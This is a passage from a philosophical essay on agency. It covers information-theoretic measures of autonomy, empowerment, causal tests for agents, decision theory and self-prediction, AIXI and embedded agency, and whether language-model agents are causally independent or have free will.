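Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared many of these measures on simulated agents with tiny neural networks. In 150 separate runs, the networks evolved through mutation and selection to follow a winding path marked with symbols that meant "left" or "right". Each symbol had a fixed meaning in one version of the task, but in two others the meaning changed from trial to trial, so agents benefited from finding out what a symbol meant and remembering it. By the end, 97 agents could complete every path.

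Albantakis calculated the 2008 measure over four time steps, using the agents' sensor readings in place of the whole environment. The measure was close to zero when the symbols had a fixed meaning and about one bit when their meaning changed. In the version with two changing symbols, she thinks this bit is probably the agent's memory of which symbol meant "right". Bertschinger (2009) also found, in a short research report titled *Autonomy*, that autonomy and memory are closely related.

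However, the score hardly varied among agents that faced the same task, though they had evolved quite different networks. It reflected what the task required more than how any one agent worked. Albantakis also calculated a causal version by setting the networks to every possible state and seeing what followed, and this varied much more. Integrated information for a whole network separated the agents by their wiring, since it is zero by definition for any network without loops between its units. An agent could therefore score zero while following the path perfectly. This could be an advantage for Hooker, who thinks an agent must be a unified whole, but Fulda identifies agents by their behaviour and would have no reason to care about it.

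Ingel and colleagues followed agents through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In one task, an agent searched a 25-square grid for food that appeared in the corners. The researchers treated the corners it was heading for as its internal state. When food rarely vanished before the agent could reach it, the best strategy was always to go after it, and the agent learned to do so. By the end of training, its unique information had fallen to zero, because anyone who knew where the food was could tell where the agent would go. By this measure, the agent became less independent as it got better at pursuing its goal.

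In their other task, agents had to reproduce a repeating pattern that was sometimes hidden. When the pattern was hidden more often, a larger share of the information about an agent's next state came from its memory. These results suggest that an agent's score can be high or low mainly because of how much information its surroundings provide at the time.

### Mutual influence and the choice of boundary

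The 2008 measure works best when the system has no effect on its environment, which is true of hardly any agent. Someone who writes a phone number on a pad and later dials it has left the information in the environment. An observer who has seen the pad can predict the call without knowing what the person remembers, so the call adds nothing to the person's score, even though they wrote the number down. When the system has full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring the environment and using $I(S';S)$.

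Neither version of the measure is reliable when a system both shapes its surroundings and responds to them, as most animals do. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) rejects mutual information as a measure of how far a system produces its own information, because things can occur together without one causing the other. A researcher who knows how the system and its environment interact can intervene to find out which is responsible. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure for this purpose, but it doesn't settle cases of synergy.

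All these calculations also assume that somebody has already decided where the system ends. Krakauer and colleagues hope to find the boundary by trying different ones, but they prove that widening it can never reduce a system's autonomy. A rabbit together with a clock on a distant wall scores higher than the rabbit alone, because the clock's current state predicts its next one well. To avoid including everything, they also ask whether the wider system receives less new information from outside than the narrower one. Adding the clock doesn't change that amount, so there is no reason to count the clock as part of the rabbit.

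### How a regulator makes one thing independent

A rabbit keeps its body temperature almost independent of the weather by making large changes to its blood flow and breathing. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, explained why such independence requires flexibility. His law of requisite variety states that a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only if it has enough variety in its responses.

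Suppose that, without heating, a greenhouse is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too cold on any night. The heater can add either nothing or 2 degrees. It does best by staying off on the two milder kinds of night and coming on for the two colder ones. The greenhouse is then at the right temperature on half the nights and one degree too cold on the other half, so one bit of variation remains in its temperature.

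No cleverer rule for using the same heater would leave less. With the heater on either setting, the four kinds of night produce four different temperatures. Anyone who knows the setting $R$ and the final temperature $T$ can therefore work out the kind of night, $D$. Since $D$ has two bits of entropy and a choice between two settings has at most one,

$H(T) \geq H(D) - H(R) \geq 2 - 1 = 1$.

If the heater could add 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees, it could keep the greenhouse at the right temperature every night. The greenhouse's temperature would then be independent of the weather, because the heater's setting would depend completely on the weather. Anyone who knew the setting could tell exactly what kind of night it was.

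This helps to explain how naturalists can say that an agent is both independent of its surroundings and highly responsive to them. The agent's flexibility makes it independent. This independence is of very little use to a rationalist, though, because the weather causes everything the heater does.

Ashby's law sets the minimum number of responses a regulator needs, but a system can have that many without regulating anything. A heater with a hundred settings would make the greenhouse's temperature less stable if it switched between them at random. A steady temperature doesn't prove that something is regulating it either, because the temperature of a deep cave hardly changes. One way to tell the difference is to disable whatever might be keeping the temperature steady. The greenhouse gets cold if someone unplugs the heater, but the cave has no such mechanism to disable.

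### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure of how much an agent is able to do in *Empowerment* (2005). It looks at the effect of an agent's possible actions on what the agent's sensors will register afterwards:

$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O)$.

Here $A$ is an action or series of actions, and $O$ is the later sensor reading. The maximum is over all probability distributions of $A$. Empowerment is therefore the most information the agent could send to its own future sensors by acting. Albantakis describes it as a measure of how well an agent can perceive its own influence on the environment.

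Suppose a robot on a five-by-five grid can sense its position, and at each step it can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right. In two steps it can reach 13 different squares from the centre but only 6 from a corner, where walls block some of its moves. If its moves always work as intended, its two-step empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or about 3.7 bits, at the centre and $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits, in the corner. If its wheels turned at random whatever it tried to do, its empowerment would be zero, because its choices would not affect where it ended up.

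Because of the maximum in the formula, empowerment doesn't depend on which actions the agent takes. A robot that sits at the centre all day has as much of it as one that crosses the grid to fetch food. Empowerment therefore measures interactive possibilities, the range of exchanges with its surroundings that a system's body, organisation and situation allow, and not how the system uses them. This partly answers the question, left open by Hooker, of how to measure an organism's room for manoeuvre. A dried-out tardigrade can survive very harsh conditions, but its empowerment is practically zero while it can't move. However, someone has to decide what counts as an action and a sensor before calculating empowerment, and Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a definition of agency to explain those terms.

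Klyubin and his co-authors suggested that, other things being equal, an agent should keep its empowerment high so that it has options for whatever it may need to do. But an agent with a goal often has to give up options to reach it. For example, a salmon leaves the ocean, where it could go almost anywhere, and swims up a narrow stream to spawn.

### Changing what actions do

Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents* (2022), propose a test that comes closer to detecting goals. On their definition, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. One of their examples is a mouse on an icy floor, with cheese somewhere to its left or right. Suppose the mouse ends up on the side it aims for with probability $p$ and slides to the opposite side otherwise, and that the cheese is on the right with probability $q$. Its chance of getting the cheese is

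$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$ if it aims right, and

$p(1-q) + (1-p)q$ if it aims left.

The difference between these is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. If the mouse usually ends up where it aims and the cheese is usually on the right, the mouse should aim right. With $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, this succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If an experimenter changes the ice so that $p$ falls below one half, a mouse that has learnt about the change should aim left, away from where the cheese probably is.

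Kenton and colleagues state the test precisely using a causal diagram with two kinds of variable. Some stand for events, such as where the mouse ends up, and others for the rules behind those events, such as how slippery the floor is and how the mouse chooses a direction. An experimenter intervenes on the rules one at a time. If changing how slippery the floor is changes how the mouse chooses, and this happens because the floor affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, the diagram shows a decision made for the sake of cheese. None of the four one-bit machines would pass, because each follows its rule regardless of the results.

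Unlike Fulda's counterfactuals about persistence and plasticity, which change what a goal requires, the test changes the effects of the system's own movements. A guided missile satisfies Fulda's counterfactuals, but if someone connected its fins backwards, an ordinary missile would turn away from its target and keep doing so. The test therefore excludes it without relying on who chose the target. It wouldn't exclude every machine, since some flight controls can adjust when damage to an aircraft changes how it handles.

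Some animals would also do badly. In the 1940s, Roger Sperry rotated frogs' eyes by half a turn, which made them strike in the opposite direction from a fly. They never learnt to correct the error. People who throw darts while wearing prism glasses also miss to one side at first, but they usually hit the target again after a few dozen throws. By this test, dart-throwing is clearly an agent's action, but the frog's strike isn't. A bacterium probably fails too if Farnsworth is right that it can't rewrite its rules for swimming, although Barandiaran and colleagues treat it as a model case of agency.

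Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar problem about thermostats. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, its thermostat would carry on as before and make the room colder and colder, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore passes the test. One could say the same of the frog, since natural selection would not have favoured frogs that struck in the wrong direction. But the frog then passes only if a long line of its ancestors counts as part of the agent. It seems better to accept that the frog has little flexibility in how it strikes, and that it may have more in other things it does.

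A mouse in a deterministic world could pass this test, just as a cheetah there could satisfy Fulda's counterfactuals. Steward would say that passing shows only that the mouse is sensitive to results, not that it settles anything. Her objection can't be tested this way, since nobody can put a mouse back into exactly the same state and see whether it does something else.

### Plasticity, empowerment and frames of reference

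*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (David Abel and colleagues, 2025) treats responsiveness and influence as two directions of the same relation. It defines an agent's plasticity as how much its observations can affect its later actions, and its empowerment as how much its actions can affect its later observations. Plasticity doesn't imply that the agent is pursuing a goal. The copier is highly plastic because its input determines what it does next, while the clock has no plasticity.

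If one swaps the roles of agent and environment, the agent's plasticity becomes the environment's empowerment. The weather, for example, has empowerment over a thermostat. Abel and colleagues also prove that plasticity and empowerment limit each other over a given period of interaction, so an agent can't have maximum plasticity and maximum empowerment at once. Roughly, this is because the record of actions and observations can contain only a limited amount of dependence, which the two directions of influence must share. For example, a listener who repeats every word someone else says can't steer the conversation. The symmetry also means that one can't tell from these measures which side is the agent, the problem that Barandiaran and colleagues tried to solve by requiring interactional asymmetry.

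In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure a system's agency except relative to a frame of reference, a set of prior choices about how to describe the system. They consider four properties that agency is supposed to involve, and argue that each depends on such choices:

- Individuality depends on where one draws the system's boundary, for instance whether a person's notebook counts as part of the person.
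- Being the source of an action depends on which variables one treats as possible causes.
- Having a goal depends on a rule for excluding trivial goals, since one could otherwise credit a stone with the goal of staying where it is.
- Adaptivity depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. A thermostat follows one unchanging rule, but it also does different things as the temperature changes.

Agency depends on a frame, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and both statements are true. However, physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has comparable rules for agency. Some frames are clearly better than others. For example, a frame that treats a cat and the person carrying it as one system can't be used to ask which of them decided to go to the kitchen.

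Naturalists who already think that agency comes in degrees can probably accept this conclusion, though Barandiaran and colleagues would resist it for individuality, because they argue that a cell distinguishes itself from its surroundings without an observer's help. A defender of agent causation has to reject it altogether. On Chisholm's theory, either the man caused the first event in his brain or he didn't, and no choice of variables could change that.

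## How decision theory treats choice as uncaused

Judea Pearl's theory of causal models gives an exact account of interventions, in which an experimenter changes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. For example, an experimenter might make a floor more slippery to see whether a mouse then aims differently. Decision theorists have applied the theory to choice by putting the chooser in the experimenter's place. In the resulting models, a choice affects other things but has no causes itself.

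### Acting as an intervention

A causal model consists of variables, with an arrow from each one to those it directly influences. To work out what would happen if someone set a variable to a certain value, Pearl deletes every arrow into it, gives it that value, and recalculates whatever depends on it.

Suppose that a fifth of people carry a certain gene. It makes them like chewing a certain leaf, so 90 per cent of carriers chew it, compared with 10 per cent of other people. The gene also brings on a disease in 80 per cent of carriers, while only 5 per cent of other people get it. The leaf itself has no effect on the disease. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are:

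| | People | People who get the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers who chew | 180 | 144 |
| Non-carriers who chew | 80 | 4 |
| Carriers who don't chew | 20 | 16 |
| Non-carriers who don't chew | 720 | 36 |

Of the 260 people who chew the leaf, 148 get the disease, or about 57 per cent. Of the 740 who don't, 52 get it, or about 7 per cent. An intervention gives a different answer. Once the arrow from the gene to chewing is gone, chewing reveals nothing about the gene, and the probability of carrying it stays at 0.2:

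$P(\text{disease} \mid do(\text{chew})) = 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.20$.

The probability given an intervention not to chew is also 0.20.

According to evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news about what they care about. This seems to imply that someone who would enjoy the leaf should refuse it, because 7 per cent is much better news than 57. According to causal decision theory, only what the act would bring about matters, so she should enjoy the leaf. This seems the better advice, since refusing it wouldn't rid her of the gene.

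Philosophers usually discuss the disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory through Newcomb's problem. A person can take a closed box alone or with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box. Taking only the closed box is evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggest, in a proposal that Schwarz discusses, that the two theories don't really disagree about rational choice. On their view, both theories can use conditional probabilities, and they differ over whether to regard the act as an intervention.

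### What the missing arrow means

One can delete the arrows into a choice without assuming, as Chisholm does, that no event causes it. In a randomised trial, for example, a coin toss might determine who chews the leaf. The toss causes the chewing, and the model requires only that the gene doesn't influence the toss. Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind. In this example, one could get the figure of 20 per cent by conditioning on a coin having assigned someone to chew.

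Someone deciding for herself doesn't toss a coin, so her gene may well influence what she chooses, as it did for the people in the table. If a doctor learned only that she had chewed the leaf, he would put her risk at 57 per cent, and the next day she should agree with him unless she knew something more about herself. A causal decision theorist can accept this. He uses the two figures of 20 per cent to compare her options, and concludes from their being equal that chewing makes no difference to her health. Used this way, the deleted arrow helps her deliberate but doesn't describe where her choice comes from.

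She may well know whether the leaf smells delicious to her. If the gene works only by making it smell delicious, her choice would then be no further evidence about the gene, and the same choice would be rational under both theories.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, came to doubt that people in Newcomb's problem could see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that a person's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it, so she can create evidence that outweighs the earlier correlation. For instance, someone who decides to chew the leaf becomes sure that she will because of that decision, without first finding out about her gene. This seems a good account of how people know what they are about to do, but the gene may still have influenced the decision.

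### Kant's practical standpoint

Kant had a related idea about the deliberator's point of view, which doesn't depend on the self outside time that he used to resolve his third antinomy. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he claims that a being who can't act except under the idea of freedom is for that reason "really free in a practical respect", as translated in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of the will and the highest good*. He means that every law that would bind a free being also binds this one. Someone deciding whether to keep a promise can't just wait for outside causes to produce an answer. If she thought they were producing it, she would attribute it to an impulse, not to her own reason.

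Kant's claim might be about what a deliberator has to believe, or about the standards she has to accept. The Kant scholar Reath defends the second reading, on which rational beings act under the idea of freedom because they are committed to certain standards of correctness. As a rough illustration, someone adding up a restaurant bill has to treat the total as depending on the prices, and trying to predict which number her brain will produce wouldn't help. But she can believe that her brain is deterministic and still add correctly.

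Kant thought that the same act could be both free and predictable. Some later philosophers have argued that freedom and predictability conflict, but only from the first-person point of view, when someone predicts their own decision.

### Predicting one's own decision

Isaac Levi's slogan for this conflict was "deliberation crowds out prediction". He and Wolfgang Spohn held that people can't coherently assign any probability to the acts they are choosing between. More philosophers accept the weaker thesis that people can't be certain which of these acts they will choose. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), sets out the arguments for the stronger thesis and rejects them.

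The main arguments assume that the odds at which people would bet on something show how probable they think it is. Suppose someone would rather stay at home than go to a concert, and the difference is worth £4 to her. A friend offers a bet that costs £10 and pays £15 if she goes. The gain of £5 is enough to make her take the bet and go. If the bet cost £4 and paid £6, the odds would be the same, but the gain would be only £2, so she would refuse it and stay at home. Spohn concludes that her choice depends on the size of the gain, not the odds, so no odds can measure how likely she thinks she is to go.

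Rabinowicz replies that this assumes she is certain she will go if she takes the bet. If she suspects she might still stay home, she could reasonably refuse the bet. He concedes that a more careful version of the argument succeeds against betting odds, because offering someone a bet on her own act can change how likely she is to do it. But he thinks this shows only that bets are a bad way to measure people's beliefs about their own acts, not that people don't have such beliefs.

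Levi's argument runs as follows:

1. If someone is certain that she won't do something, it isn't one of her options.
2. If she assigned probabilities to her options, she would be willing to bet on the best one at any odds, since she could do it and collect the winnings. Its probability would therefore be 1, and the probability of any worse option would be 0.
3. The worse options would then not be options at all, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.
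4. Therefore, she can't assign probabilities to her options.

Rabinowicz attacks the second step. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, yet unwilling to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Similarly, someone may be willing both to bet on an act and to do it, yet unwilling to bet unless she is sure she will do it. This reply is convincing because the bet is good only in combination with the act.

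Spohn also argued that these probabilities have no use, since people choose the act they like best however probable it is. Rabinowicz answers that they can save time, because it makes sense to think less about an unattractive option that one is unlikely to choose. They also help explain some kinds of indecision. In one well-known example, a man believes that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. As he leans towards Aleppo, he comes to expect Death there, so Damascus looks safer, and as he leans towards Damascus, the reverse happens. It's hard to explain his wavering unless he has some expectation about what he will do.

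Joyce's earlier paper *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) argues that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to any plausible account of human agency, although they play no part in justifying those acts. Levi defended his view again in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. According to *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, the disagreement is often about words. If probabilities are defined as dispositions to bet, deliberation does crowd them out, but a slightly broader definition allows people to have probabilities for their own acts.

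Whichever definition one prefers, predicting that one will do something is different from deciding to do it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a hypothetical volunteer who lets neuroscientists implant a chip that controls his thoughts and behaviour. They tell him that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime, so he predicts that he will go, but he hasn't thereby decided to. A decision also gives someone a view of their own future, but one based on reasons for acting rather than evidence about what is likely.

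Predictions can still be relevant to a decision. Someone who knows that he drinks too much at parties may sensibly stay at home. Even Levi can allow this, because the drinking would be a later choice. It would be different if he were already at the party, deciding whether to drink, and treated his record as settling the question. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also rejects a complete ban on predicting oneself in deliberation, but argues that what one would ideally do still has some importance, even for people who expect to fall short of it.

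None of this makes a choice uncaused. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, considers whether a free agent's acts might sometimes be impossible to predict even with complete information and no randomness in how the agent decides. The obvious case is someone who learns the prediction and does the opposite. But an engineer could wire a lamp to do the same, so that it went on whenever a screen showed "off" and off whenever the screen showed "on". Although no prediction on that screen could be right, someone who wrote predictions on paper and kept them in a drawer could be right every time.

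### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, takes the separation between chooser and world much further. At each step AIXI sends out an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. It chooses its action at step $k$ by the formula

$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$.

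The last sum covers every computer program $q$ that might be the environment. A universal computer $U$ runs each program on AIXI's actions, and a program counts only if it produces exactly the observations and rewards in question. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so one that is ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. The rest of the formula averages over what the environment might send back and selects the action with the highest expected total reward up to a final step $m$, assuming that AIXI will choose in the same way at every later step.

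In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from body. They compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is running his mind. AIXI's actions respond to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can change the rule it uses to choose them.

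AIXI is therefore unmoved in a sense closer to Aristotle's than to Chisholm's. The formula and the history determine what it does, except when two actions tie, so it has no power to do otherwise given the same past. But the formula never changes, and AIXI is not part of any world it considers, because it considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can run AIXI exactly. A robot that reasoned this way might learn that smashing its own computer makes the screen go black, but it couldn't represent the fact that it would stop choosing.

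### When the agent is part of the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares Alexei, a video-game player in AIXI's position, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she wants to change. Emmy has no clear boundary across which she sends and receives signals. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She can think about and change herself, and she is made of parts like those of everything around her.

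These differences make it hard to say what choosing is. Alexei can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into results, and look for the presses with the best result. Emmy's choice is one of the facts about her world, and she makes only one choice. Suppose she can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and already knows that she will take the ten. The conditional probability of an outcome $B$, given that she takes the five, is then

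$P(B \mid \text{five}) = P(B \text{ and five})/P(\text{five}) = 0/0$,

which is undefined, so she can't compare her options in this way.

Reasoning by logical proof can go wrong more badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own code and the code of its tiny world, which pays out whatever amount the program takes. The program searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take 5 I get $x$, and if I take 10 I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect it to take the 10. But let S be the statement "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0". The program can then reason like this:

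1. Suppose there is a proof of S. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the 5.
2. S is then true. Its first half is plainly true, and its second half is true because logicians count an "if" statement as true when the "if" part is false.
3. A proof of S would therefore make S true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a proof of S would make S true can also prove S.
5. The program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the 5.

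Taking the 5 makes the absurd statement about the 10 true, so the program never detects its mistake, even if it runs for longer.

One remedy is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, but Demski and Garrabrant think it works better to have the agent try each action occasionally, without being able to predict when. With uncertainty alone, a robot that always turns left might believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then expect turning right to be a disaster, because it associates turning right with being damaged. One way to make the agent try each action is to have it take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of its next one, which makes the weaker thesis about self-prediction a design rule.

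Even this can mislead an agent, because an unpredictable act may have different results from a habitual one. Suppose an applicant for a job as a security guard meets an interviewer who can read his character. The interviewer might overlook a single random theft but would never hire a habitual thief. If the applicant learned about the effects of stealing only from his random thefts, he would underestimate how much being a thief would hurt his chances of getting the job.

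People have no trouble taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that the problem looks easy from outside because whoever describes it has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. Pearl makes the same separation when he deletes arrows. A theorist can easily do this for an agent, but nobody has fully explained how an agent inside the world does it for itself.

Separating a choice from its causes is even harder when the agent has copies. Suppose two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. If we delete the causal arrows into the first program's choice and hold the second's choice fixed, the first should refuse. But the programs can't choose differently from each other, so this reasoning relies on outcomes that will never happen. Demski and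 Garrabrant leave open whether such a program should think of itself as controlling both choices.

### Later theories of embedded agents

One way to put AIXI into its world is to have it predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version that treats its actions and observations as one sequence. They proved that it can fail to learn even an environment that repeats each action back to it. But the proof relies on a sequence of actions that no computer could generate, and they don't know whether the agent would ever produce one. They also proved that adjusting the agent's probabilities so that they add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate.

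*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents whose hypotheses each cover a whole universe, including the agent itself. Such an agent learns about the world from its own actions as well as its observations. Its choice to cooperate is evidence that similar agents will cooperate, so it can reasonably cooperate with its copy. Meulemans and colleagues get this result by using ordinary conditional probabilities instead of interventions. The drawback is that an agent that reasoned this way and knew only the statistics about the leaf would refuse to chew it.

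These agents are part of the world, but they still resemble the deliberator Levi described. The theory requires every action to have a nonzero probability, because otherwise the agent would face the same division by zero as Emmy. When the ideal version of the agent chooses, it also ignores its prediction of what it will do and compares only the consequences of its options. A simpler version uses predictions of its own behaviour, but only for its later choices, which Levi thought people could predict too.

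Meulemans and colleagues remark that their agents act as if their actions decide which universe they live in. They illustrate this with deterministic universes. In each one, the agent's actions are already fixed, but the agent doesn't know which universe it is in. By choosing an action, it rules out every universe in which it does something else. With enough experience its predictions become accurate, provided that its initial hypotheses include the true universe. Meulemans and colleagues construct a set of hypotheses that meets this condition, but only for idealised agents that no real computer could run.

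### What the rationalist can keep

The rationalist conception is largely right about what deliberation is like. People deciding what to do have to consider acts they won't perform, and they can't leave the decision to a forecast of their own behaviour. When they compare the effects of their options, they can usually ignore whatever is causing them to choose. All this would be true even of someone convinced that the past determines everything.

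Deliberation requires a weaker assumption than Chisholm's. A deliberator has to suppose that what she does depends on what she decides, and that she hasn't decided yet. Both can be true in a deterministic world. A rationalist might find it strange if every agent had to act on a false assumption, but determinism doesn't have that consequence. She would need to suppose that nothing determines her decision only if she took the deleted arrow as a fact about her place in nature. Someone choosing whether to chew the leaf can properly ignore her gene when she compares her options, but once she has chewed it, she has evidence that she carries the gene and good reason to see a doctor.

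## Whether artificial agents are causally independent

Someone deciding whether to chew a leaf can ignore her gene while she compares her options, but anyone explaining her choice has to consider it. The causes of a language-model agent's choices are unusually easy to list. Suppose a programmer gives such an agent a bug report in the evening and finds the bug fixed in the morning. Nobody told the agent which file to edit, yet engineers can say a good deal about what led it to that file.

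### Prior causes in training and prompts

At each step the model receives the text so far, which includes the programmer's instructions, its own earlier output and the results from its tools. Using this text and billions of numbers that training fixed in advance, it calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software that runs the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When the tokens form a command, the harness (the software that manages the model's tools and memory) carries it out. Every edit therefore has causes in the training, the text and the draws.

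The draws usually come from a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called a seed. Engineers can therefore come close to carrying out the replays that van Inwagen imagined for Alice. If they restore the same text, seed and files, and the hardware does its arithmetic in the same order, the agent does the same thing again. If the draws came from radioactive decay instead, which may be undetermined, the agent's next step might be undetermined too, but it is hard to believe that this would make the agent the source of its actions.

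Nobody can run this test on a human being. People's actions also have causes, such as hunger and upbringing, and whether these causes determine what people do is an open question. A rationalist can therefore hope that human beings pass the test that the artificial agent fails. But if any prior cause were enough to fail, Tony wouldn't have been acting when he bought the chocolate cake his wife asked for.

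Most people don't seem to demand that much independence. For *What does “free will” mean?* (2025), researchers gave 197 Americans five stories about people whose behaviour depended on factors beyond their control. Most thought the person had free will when the factor was a preference, a genetic trait, brain function or advertising, but most denied it when it was a drug that produces compliance.

A language model's initial training is more like genes and upbringing than like the drug, even though developers train it to follow instructions. The drug presumably overrides what someone already wants, whereas a model has no wants before training. Retraining that reverses a disposition the model already has would be closer to the drug.

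### Starting from within

An agent may work for hours after a single instruction. During that time, its next step depends on its own notes and results rather than on the programmer. The philosopher Sven Nyholm nevertheless argued in 2018 that such machines don't act on their own, because human beings initiate, supervise and manage what they do. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025), which defends the possibility of artificial free will, Christian List replies that a system waiting for a prompt may be like a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody defined in advance.

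Comparing artificial agents with humans supports List's view. If an employee starts a job because her manager asked her to, she still does the job herself. Aristotle even thought that a sleeping animal wakes because of food that came from outside it.

It is less clear whether the agent is the model alone or the model together with its harness, the software that sends it text. The model calculates only when it receives text, so it never starts anything on its own. The two together can keep going all night, because each result leads to another calculation. List attributes free will to the whole system, not to the computer that runs it, and it seems reasonable likewise to treat the model and harness together as the agent.

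A harness could also contain a timer that started the agent every morning, but an alarm clock does the same. A hungry animal looks for food because its own condition has changed. An agent that monitored its own software and began repairs when it found a fault would be more like the animal than an agent with a timer would. Human beings clearly move from within, and a language-model agent can do so to some extent if the harness counts as part of it.

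### Random sampling

The programmer can't tell from the bug report exactly what the agent will do, partly because the draws are random. The model gives each possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$.

$T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that leads the agent to edit the file and one that leads it to run the tests, and the first scores one point higher. The probability that the agent edits the file is then 73 per cent at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2.

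Small chances also add up. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of leaving its most likely route at each of 100 steps, it will follow that route to the end in only about 37 per cent of runs.

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this variability isn't choice, because randomness makes an outcome uncertain without making anyone its author. He is right about sampling, for much the same reason that luck is a problem for undetermined human choices. With greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, the agent would still read the code and look for the fault, so any authorship it has can't come from randomness.

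But sampling isn't evidence against authorship either. If the agent runs the tests 99 times out of 100, its training and what it has read explain that step much better than the random draw does. Human nerve cells also behave somewhat randomly, and few people conclude from this that humans never make choices.

People can make choices that others predict. List's friends know that he dislikes alcohol and can predict that he will order something else, but he still chooses his drink. Independence in the statistical sense only requires that a system's behaviour be hard to predict from its surroundings. Both the programmer and the agent meet this condition to some degree, since someone who had read the agent's notes could predict its next command better than someone who knew only the bug report. The one-bit clock also met it, so meeting it shows little about agency.

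Keshet adds that developers use sampling only when running a model, not when training it. That is true of the stage in which a model learns to predict text that people wrote. But many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own attempts and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Random draws can therefore help form its later dispositions, somewhat as Kane's self-forming actions help form a person's character. The comparison is limited, because the developers decide what counts as success.

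### Goals from outside

Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that AI systems mostly get their goals from the people who operate them. A passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car works out how to get there. The system is free to choose its sub-goals and plans, whereas human beings also change their final goals.

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. According to Chai and Railton, its developers found that it played better as they removed human input, and it made entirely new moves. But it couldn't change its final goal, which was to win.

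The critique *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* draws on Kane to argue that a goal developers wrote into a system doesn't originate in that system, however cleverly the system pursues it. If the test is whether an agent is the ultimate source of its goals, Strawson's regress suggests that humans fail it too. Many of a developer's own goals, for example, came from parents, teachers and natural selection.

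The critique also proposes a test that people can pass, which is whether a system can revise its ultimate goals in light of its values. For example, a lawyer who always wanted to be rich may decide she would rather teach. She judges her old ambition by other values she already had, but the change is still hers.

A language-model agent can do something similar on a smaller scale. If a user asks it to write a program that steals passwords, it may refuse because of dispositions its developers gave it. It is then independent of its user but not of its developers. Similarly, a child may refuse to join in bullying because of what her parents taught her, and we credit her with the refusal. But she may spend years questioning what they taught her, whereas most agents start each task with the same trained model and lose anything they conclude during it unless the harness stores it. Human beings therefore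 do better on this test, though the difference seems to be one of degree.

### The case for free will in AI

List thinks we should judge artificial systems by the conditions we already use for people. On his account, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It has alternative possibilities to choose from.
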